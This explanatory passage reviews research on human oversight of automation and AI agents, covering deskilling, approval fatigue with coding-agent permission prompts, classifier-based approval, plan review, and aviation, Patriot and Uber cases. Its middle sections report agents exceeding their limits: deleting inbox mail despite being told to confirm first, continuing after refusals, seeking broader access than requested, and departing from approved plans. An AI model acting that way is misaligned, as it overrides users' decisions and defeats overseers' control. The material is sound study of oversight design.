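In the experiment, the coin flips pushed different analysts in different directions, but in practice thousands of analysts may use one model with the same preferences. The researchers warn that this could create a false consensus, in which many teams seem to have reached the same conclusion independently.

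### Skill after routine use of an aid

Regular advice may also change how well people work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They looked at doctors at four Polish centres who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marked suspected growths on the screen. Because the system was active only on some days, the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

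Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of the 648 after. The true fall is plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who become used to the aid are less focused and less motivated when it is off.

This before-and-after design cannot establish that AI caused the fall, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each patient, and the researchers had no data on how long the inspections took. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, though more of them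 were men, which tends to raise it. The researchers adjusted for differences like these, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some probably remain. The fall was also largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, and unusually high rates often fall later by chance.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI aid. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the period with the aid and 27.2% after it, not a significant change. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the aid. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, not significantly different from their starting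 rate after adjustment for differences between patients.

The two results may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may fade once the aid is gone. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the aid than without it, and may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. At least in medicine, it is reasonable to worry that assistance erodes skill, but there is no firm proof.

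If it does happen, it also weakens the person's control over the advice. A manager who has relied on the agent's lists for a year may no longer know the folders well enough to notice that a contract is among the clutter.

### Countermeasures and their costs

The most direct countermeasure is for the person to judge before seeing the advice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording the person's view before the agent shows its advice, which prevents anchoring and leaves a record for later review. On the shared drive, the manager would have to search the folders unaided, which is the job the agent was supposed to take over. It would take less work to judge a sample of fifty files first and compare the results with the agent's list.

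Asking people to make a judgement before they hear a machine's advice may not keep that judgement independent. In Anthropic's experiment, analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. A coin flip had determined which argument they heard, so their final judgements depended partly on chance, even though it is often right to change one's mind after hearing a good argument.

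According to IT之家, the researchers suggest that agents could ask for the user's position first or present the strongest case for each option. Two arguments take longer to read than one, and the user still has to choose between them. Presenting both cases also doesn't help with errors of omission, because the agent can't argue for or against a file it never listed.

In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested several ways to reduce errors. Instructing students to verify everything made no significant difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each message or having them work in pairs instead of alone. Explaining errors of commission and omission beforehand helped students follow fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after the usual training. That was still more than two in five, and the training had no effect on omissions.

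Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly work without AI to preserve their skill, but this can harm others. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with an AI aid and 36.7% without one. If the aid helps that much, doctors who practise without it will miss growths in some patients that they would have found with it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that such trials overstate the benefit, because the doctors in them may have become worse at working without the aid.

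Feedback is easier to get on the shared drive. The company could keep deleted files for a few months and tell the manager which ones people asked for, although this would use some of the space the manager wanted to free.

Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI, and do not estimate how much time these measures take. Extra questions can also cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they are agreeing to. It makes sense to save the slower measures for decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as those about the accounts folder.

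### What assistance secures

Even a manager who follows every recommendation has some protection, because no file disappears until the manager deletes it. If the agent misreads every date on the drive overnight, the only result is a bad list. The manager or a colleague can find the mistake the next day, and nobody has to stop the agent urgently. The manager's pace also limits how quickly harm can occur, though this helps little if the manager deletes everything on the list at once.

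The company can strengthen this protection by letting the agent read the drive but not delete from it. Otherwise, the protection depends on the agent following its instructions.

Making a machine wait for a person to act prevents only the harm its own actions could cause, not the harm of failing to act. If neither the AI nor the doctor notices an adenoma, it isn't removed. If the manager of a shared drive is away for two weeks, the drive may fill up and stop everyone from saving their work. Assistance therefore suits a drive with a month's space left much better than a car that needs to brake within a second.

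## Machines that act only after a person agrees

Approval saves the manager of the shared drive more work than assistance does, because the agent also deletes the files and the manager only says yes or no. But the agent will delete a file even if the manager approves the deletion carelessly, so approval protects the drive only if the manager thinks before answering.

Most of the evidence about how people answer when a machine asks permission comes from coding agents, which write commands for a computer to run. Many of these agents ask before running each command, so their makers can count how often people agree.

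### From proposal to execution

Suppose the company gives the clean-up to Claude Code in its manual mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in this mode the agent can read files without approval, but needs approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The manager types "delete the old files we no longer need".

The agent looks through the folders and proposes a command, `find /shared -type f -mtime +2190 -delete`. The program around the language model holds the command back and displays it in a prompt. The manager can refuse, agree, or agree and turn off the prompt for similar commands. If the manager agrees, the program runs the command, which deletes the files. If the manager refuses, the program reports the refusal to the agent, which may propose something else.

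The program has to enforce the wait for approval, since asking the agent to wait may not be enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway.

A refusal may also cover less than the person intends. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One had refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The agent stopped asking but carried on with the work, and the practitioner could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. The manager who refuses the command on the shared drive may likewise mean "leave the old files alone", while the agent applies the refusal only to that command. Salerno and colleagues recommend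 that tools let people reject either a single action or a whole approach.

### What the person needs to know

The proposed command deletes every file that nobody has changed for 2,190 days (six years), which looks like what the manager asked for. It will delete the signed contract even if someone read it last week, because people don't normally edit a contract after signing it. To see the problem, the manager would have to know what the command does, which files it affects, and that one of them is the only copy of something the company needs. The prompt shows only the command, so a manager who cannot read it learns little from the prompt.

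*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey of permission designs, found that most approval prompts in actual products show a raw command on a single line, and that this is the least informative kind of prompt. Even an expert may learn little from a prompt to run a script, because it shows the script's name but not its contents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

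Sometimes a person fully understands a proposed action but misses the danger because it lies in an earlier step. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows where the report's contents came from can see that sending it would break the user's instructions.

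Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
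| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The fullest prompts cut unsafe approvals by around half, but people took about twice as long to decide. Organising the facts around the consequence seemed to help a little more than listing them in order, though the difference could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the danger depended on several linked steps, they approved 7 out of 30 with each of the two fullest prompts.

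A prompt can describe a consequence only if the software has detected it. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. In the other cases, the prompt would not have mentioned the violation, which the person most needed to know about.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone, and how. The manager could make a much better decision if the prompt read "Move 4,112 files, including 37 from the contracts folder, to the recycle bin for 30 days". A request to delete the same files permanently could require a second confirmation.

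### Approval fatigue

Better prompts help only people who read them. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Microsoft's Windows Vista asked for permission before programs made important changes to a computer. *User Account Control* (Fathi, 2008) reported that people running their own home computers approved 89% of these prompts, and 91% after a major update. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared, compared with 83% when the prompts were redesigned.

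A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all commands. Anthropic acknowledges that most approval prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but believes that a 97% approval rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

Users' own accounts support this. Salerno and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, and 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee said careful reading defeated the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

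If the manager tires of the dialog box and chooses "Always Allow" for deletions, the agent no longer needs approval and can delete later files autonomously. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either told it not to ask again about shell commands or used a mode that bypasses permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a safer version in which "Always Allow" applied only within a specific boundary.

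People could also set rules before the agent starts, when they have time to think. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and other tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. People who approved every action one by one blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. Another group first set rules for which kinds of action the agent could take, had to ask about or could never take, and blocked only about 40%.

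The rules did little because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked. Yan recruited some members of this group separately, so the comparison was not fully random. Still, people had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in the group.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

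Approval rates and surveys cannot show how many dangerous commands people miss. Anthropic tried to measure this by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in an environment created for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not that it was about their response to permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran, even if approved.

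The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check caught 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only 6 that the check had allowed, so both caught 137 and both missed 110. Requiring both to agree before a command could run would have caught 943, only 6 more than the automated check alone.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but there are other possible explanations. For example, if testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts, the later figure would reflect a larger share of careless testers.

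There are good reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and fewer prompts let customers get more work out of it. The testers worked on projects they did not own and had little to lose from a mistake. A developer protecting years of their own work might check more carefully. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have made them unusually easy for the automated check to catch.

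Anthropic's second comparison, which used real sessions from May and June 2026, is weaker evidence. A model graded sessions that the company's safety system had flagged, scoring how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These figures do not show how common harm was across all sessions. Users also chose which mode to use, and Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to be serious, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work done in each mode. The model may also have made grading errors.

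The difference in the main experiment is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it. If developers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still catch only 41%. Other experiments have found higher rates, but under very different conditions:

| Experiment | People deciding | How common unsafe requests were | Unsafe requests people refused |
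|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One planted in each session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, shortest prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

People may look harder when they keep finding problems. The table cannot show how large this effect is, because the three experiments also used different tasks and different kinds of unsafe request. Anthropic's test, with a single dangerous command among routine ones, is probably the closest to an ordinary working day. It is good evidence that people miss most dangerous commands in those conditions, but the 13.6% figure may not apply to other users.

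### Ten dangerous commands among 10,000

Suppose a company's developers receive 10,000 permission prompts, ten of them for dangerous commands. If they reject 3% of all prompts, as Claude Code users do, they reject 300. If they catch dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6%, an average of only 1.36 of those 300 rejections, or about one in 220, stop a dangerous command.

Now suppose an automated check reviews the same commands, catching 89% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocking 0.4% of the harmless ones.

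| Average result for 10,000 commands | People approving each one | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands stopped, out of 10 | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| Dangerous commands allowed | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| Harmless commands stopped, out of 9,990 | About 299 | About 40 |
| Share of stopped commands that were dangerous | About 1 in 220 | About 1 in 5 |

The two rates for the automated check come from different tests. The 89% comes from the planted commands in the August study, and the 0.4% comes from 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, which the company reported in March. No single test has shown both rates, and a stricter check usually raises more false alarms.

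The number of dangerous commands is also invented. If there were 100 instead of ten, about one human rejection in 22 would stop a dangerous command. The other rejections are not necessarily mistakes, because a developer may refuse a harmless command that is slow, unnecessary or not what they had in mind. An automated safety check would not be expected to stop such a command. But only a very small number of rejections would protect a company that relies on its developers to reject dangerous commands.

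### Passing routine approval to a classifier

In Anthropic's auto mode, a second AI model, the *classifier*, takes over routine approval from the user. The agent can read files and edit those in its working folder without review, and the classifier checks most other actions before they run. If it blocks one, the agent looks for another way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

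In one case at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing information. The agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked the attempt. Under manual approval, a person would have had to notice from a permission prompt that the role gave more access than the user had requested.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, and newer versions use it more widely for interactive sessions. Many people will therefore start with an agent that doesn't ask them to approve each action. This is supervised autonomy only while someone is watching, although auto mode's classifier can still block an action when no one is.

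When a classifier refers a problematic action to a person, the person may still approve it. Yan's study included a third group, for whom an AI classifier approved some actions and referred the rest to the person. The classifier referred all seven actions that went beyond the user's request, but people still approved them 46% of the time.

The classifier also makes mistakes. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried a dangerous action beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss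 rate.

The software developer Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely. But he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the planted commands, and he would like independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about its resistance to malicious instructions. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. On the shared drive, that could mean giving the agent no access to the contracts folder.

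Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though its own testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. Checking a few important changes with time to think is different from answering dozens of prompts while trying to finish something else. Careful review may work much better, although the experiment with 1,053 testers did not test it.

### Approving a plan instead of each action

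Claude Code users are much more willing to reject a plan than a command. They rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts.

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the task and proposes a plan before it edits anything. Anthropic's documentation lists three main responses. The user can approve the plan and let the agent continue in auto mode, approve it but review each edit, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. For the shared drive, the plan might be to delete all files that nobody has used for six years, except those in the accounts folder. The manager doesn't need to know how to read a command to see that the plan should leave out the contracts folder too.

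Users usually see a plan before the work begins, when changing course is easy, and they read one document instead of answering dozens of prompts. These advantages may help explain why they reject plans more often. But users also reject a plan to change a minor detail, so the 39% rejection rate does not measure how well they spot danger. Anthropic's experiment did not test whether users spot dangerous plans, because it planted only dangerous commands.

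Experienced developers already put much of their effort into planning. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them and found that planning with the agent was one of their main forms of oversight, alongside setting limits, watching it work and reviewing the results. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who had agents ask them for missing details, or compared plans from several agents to find weak assumptions. These developers also kept the plan visible during the work. One developer complained that agents were "pretty bad at preserving product direction over time" unless developers imposed some structure.

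When a person approves only an agent's plan, the agent may still act differently. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers may treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees asked an agent to change a single project in a shared workspace, and it changed others as well.

An agent can also depart from a plan while appearing to follow it. The manager approved deleting files that nobody had *used* for six years, but the command at the start of this example selects files that nobody has *changed* for six years. The command would delete the signed contract that someone read last week, although the plan would keep it. Before running the command, the program could list the files it would remove, giving the manager a chance to find the contract.

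## Machines that act unless a person stops them

With either a veto window or continuous watching, the agent can keep deleting files while the manager of the shared drive is at lunch, but the manager's task is different in each case.

With a veto window, the agent announces a specific deletion while the file is still there, and the manager has until a deadline to stop it. With continuous watching, the agent announces nothing, so the manager has to spot a wrong deletion among the right ones, often after it has happened. A veto window therefore reduces how much the manager has to notice unaided, provided that the announcement reaches someone.

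Veto windows also work only when the machine acts slowly enough for people to follow. An agent that deletes 50 files a second, with a one-minute window for each, would have 3,000 announcements open at any moment. It could announce the deletion of a whole folder at once, but then the manager might miss the one contract inside it.

### Management by consent and management by exception

In aviation research, *management by consent* means that the automation needs the pilot's approval before it acts. Under *management by exception*, the automation can start actions by itself, and the pilot steps in only when something seems wrong.

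For *Automation management strategies*, Olson and Sarter asked 206 airline pilots about automation that needs their consent to act and automation that acts unless they stop it. The pilots strongly preferred giving consent, mostly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards the second kind when they were short of time, when their workload was high, or when the task was not critical. A busy pilot understandably wants fewer questions, but also has less attention left for watching the automation. About 78% said that automation had surprised them at least once. Many also said that overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both.

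Requiring pilots' consent before the automation acted protected them less than they might have expected. For *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001), Olson and Sarter had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

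Olson (2001) explains in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check only the readings that should confirm what they expect. On some aircraft, for example, changing the landing runway also deletes the altitude restrictions stored in the flight computer. Pilots who don't know this have no reason to check for the deletion. Likewise, the manager of the drive who expects the agent to delete old drafts will check that they are gone, and may never open the contracts folder.

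If pilots miss conflicts even when the automation waits for their consent, they will probably miss more when it doesn't wait.

### The time a person needs

A person can prevent irreversible harm only if this condition holds:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to halt < time until the harm becomes irreversible*

Suppose the agent starts permanently deleting files from the wrong folder at 50 a second. The manager takes 60 seconds to notice, 20 to understand the problem and decide what to do, and 2 to halt the agent. In those 82 seconds, the agent deletes 4,100 files. The table shows what happens if the company changes one thing at a time.

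| Change | Time until the agent stops | Files permanently lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 seconds | 4,100 |
| The stop button works instantly | 80 seconds | 4,000 |
| The manager notices in half the time | 52 seconds | 2,600 |
| The agent deletes one file a second | 82 seconds | 82 |
| Deleted files stay in a recoverable bin for 24 hours | 82 seconds | None, if someone restores them in time |

Although the manager is no faster, the bin makes the largest difference because it moves the deadline from the moment of deletion to a day later. A day is more than a thousand times as long as the manager took to stop the agent. A veto window also moves the deadline, by delaying the deletion instead of making it reversible. The bin does not help if the agent can empty it, or if the run starts on Friday night and nobody looks until Monday.

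Air accidents show that any of the four steps can take too long. Olson describes a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Its crew meant to fly to a point called Rozo but entered "R" in the flight computer, which was the code for a radio beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned almost completely around while descending among mountains. The crew took nearly a minute to realise that the aircraft was going the wrong way, and it hit a mountain.

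In the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, the pilots knew something was wrong but could not work out what. The copilot had accidentally switched on a mode that set the autopilot to climb while the pilots were trying to land. At the time, the aircraft's design did not let them overpower the autopilot by pushing on the controls. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. To recover, the pilots needed a correct diagnosis or a control that worked, not just a quicker reaction.

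### Stepping in too early or too late

Deciding may take far longer than 20 seconds when the evidence is unclear. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) asked four air traffic controllers, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher to imagine a future system in which aircraft choose their own routes and controllers step in only for exceptions. In one scenario, an aircraft lost radio contact just after reporting that it was starting to climb, with rush-hour traffic approaching.

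One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft, but others objected that this would be a scramble. Taking control of only the nearest ones would leave controlled and uncontrolled aircraft in the same airspace. Warning the traffic would help little because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was heading. After running out of options, one controller asked, "do we have to do anything?"

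Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who intervenes early has little evidence to justify the disruption, but one who waits for evidence may be too late to act on it. The manager of the drive would face the same choice after seeing ten odd deletions. The deletions might be harmless, and stopping the run could waste an afternoon, but waiting to be certain could mean losing thousands of files.

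Experience may not resolve the dilemma, because if the manager stops the run early and nothing bad happens, it is hard to tell whether anything bad would have happened otherwise. An alarm does not resolve it either, since someone still has to choose how much evidence should set off the alarm. Dekker and Woods would prefer automation that continuously shows how much difficulty it is having, so that the supervisor can look into a problem before it becomes urgent. Their discussions involved only six people and had no hard time limit, so they cannot show how often controllers would freeze in practice, though real time pressure is unlikely to have made the choice easier.

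### Why people stop noticing

In the shared-drive example, noticing takes the longest. Much of the research on why people cannot monitor for long goes back to Norman Mackworth, who in the 1940s tested people on a task that resembled watching a wartime radar screen for enemy targets. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter, 2018) recounts that people detected fewer targets as time went on, even though they were instructed and motivated to do well. Telling the manager to concentrate is therefore unlikely to be enough.

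Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) adds that designers often automate a task because people make mistakes at it, then ask people to catch the automation's mistakes. The supervisor also gets less practice as the automation improves. An agent that deletes the wrong folder once a year is much better than one that does so every week, but its supervisor will have had very little practice at catching the mistake.

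Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied what happens when such a supervisor has to take over, by giving people a computerised adviser for a navigation task and then making it fail. People with a poorer understanding of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris attributed this *out-of-the-loop performance problem* mainly to the change from actively working on a task to passively following it. People who kept more control over the task lost less of their understanding.

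The disputed lumberjack effect, which Onnasch and colleagues reported in a 2014 analysis of 18 experiments, fits this explanation. But automation does not always make people less aware. Olson cites research in which it freed pilots from the details of flying and gave them a better grasp of the overall route. Its effect on awareness seems to depend on whether it reduces the workload without hiding information that the person needs.

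Too little work can be as harmful as too much. Olson notes that cockpit automation tends to reduce pilots' workload during the cruise, when it is already low, and increase it during departure and arrival, when it is already high. Bored pilots are worse at monitoring, and overloaded pilots concentrate on a few prominent signs and ignore the rest.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of experience with it as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if its operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it. The Army used automatic mode against ballistic missiles because they leave too little time for a person to take part in every step.

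*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The two mistakes killed three aircrew.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria were very broad, and the jet's descent matched them. The jet also did not answer the Patriot's electronic request to identify itself, most likely because of a power failure that its crew could not see.

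The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a nearby unit and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The Ministry of Defence reports that the crew launched the missile, so this was closer to approving a launch in a hurry than to failing to stop an automatic one.

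After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley explains that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. Later in the campaign, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. A battalion-level officer ordered units to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a launch. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor detected a US Navy F/A-18 with its seeker and destroyed it.

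Standby had worked like an approval step, since nothing could fire until a person acted. The order to get ready removed that protection, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and believed the board was judging with hindsight.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not the conditions in Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very small error rate could lead to the shooting down of a friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

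More human control would also have made it harder to stop missiles. The Board judged that Patriots had probably stopped all nine missiles, and none caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required specific authorisation for every Patriot launch, which Hawley considers impractical because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly. No more missiles came, so the new rule was never tested.

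Hawley doubts that putting more responsibility on operators would be enough. The Army's training had emphasised routine drills over judgement. In a 2003 briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that years of focusing on ballistic missiles had let some of the operators' skills "atrophy". It has since added training on similar incidents and on how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that it may be too much to expect anyone to supervise such a complex system reliably.

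### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, records that the driver had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes, and gives the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash.

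The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to Smart Cities Dive, it kept reclassifying her, including as a vehicle and as "other", so it could not predict her path. It identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the NTSB's finding that the driver had been looking down towards her phone for an extended period.

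An attentive driver might have seen Herzberg in time, but one who relied on the car to recognise the danger would have had 1.2 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake or swerve. In this case, the person could back up the machine's detection only by watching the road all the time, as if driving.

Uber had also made the supervisor's failure more dangerous. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months earlier the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, while General Motors' Cruise used two. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Volvo had built automatic emergency braking into the car, but it was off whenever Uber's system was in control.

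Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If that is right, better detection would have gained more time than any realistic improvement in the driver's reactions.

### Drivers who supervise their own cars

Uber employed its safety driver to watch the road, whereas owners of partly automated cars do the same job without pay or much training. In September 2024 the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published two studies of such drivers, each lasting a month. In the first, three groups drove Volvos with Pilot Assist, a level 2 system. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that one group was distracted more than 30% of the time it used the system. The researchers linked the system to more distraction in all three groups.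 But drivers choose when to use such a system, and may use it on easier roads where a glance away seems safe.

The second study followed 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot or a similar system. They drove more than 19,300 kilometres with it and set off 3,858 attention warnings, according to Malay Mail (2024). That is about one warning every five kilometres. They took around three seconds on average to respond, usually by nudging the steering wheel. A nudge shows that a hand is on the wheel, but the driver may still be looking at a phone. Three seconds is quick enough to silence a reminder, but it is more than twice as long as the final 1.2 seconds in Tempe.

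Partial automation, which controls steering and speed under the driver's supervision, adds comfort, but an earlier IIHS study found no measurable safety benefit beyond that of crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. Emergency braking needs no supervision because it acts when the driver has failed to brake.

Some researchers have concluded that carmakers should abandon the supervisor's role. Cabrall and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Banks and others analyzed video from people driving a Tesla with Autopilot and found signs of complacency and too much trust. Banks and colleagues suggested that a person should either drive or not drive, with no role in between. However, when Cabrall and colleagues surveyed influential research on keeping supervisors attentive, fewer than about 5% of the studies proposed avoiding the role, while around 70% or more proposed supporting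 the supervisor's thinking or making better use of information from the surroundings.

### How experienced users watch a coding agent

As people gain experience with AI agents, they are moving from approving the agent's actions towards supervising it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured this among users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

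Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong, which the company takes as a sign of active monitoring. It argues that people can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

That interpretation is plausible, but the data do not show how many problems users missed. A 9% interruption rate could come from people who catch nearly every serious mistake or from people who catch very few. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. People who have stopped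 approving actions must also interrupt to object, when they could once have clicked "no". Users who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start, since people who disliked the agent probably left.

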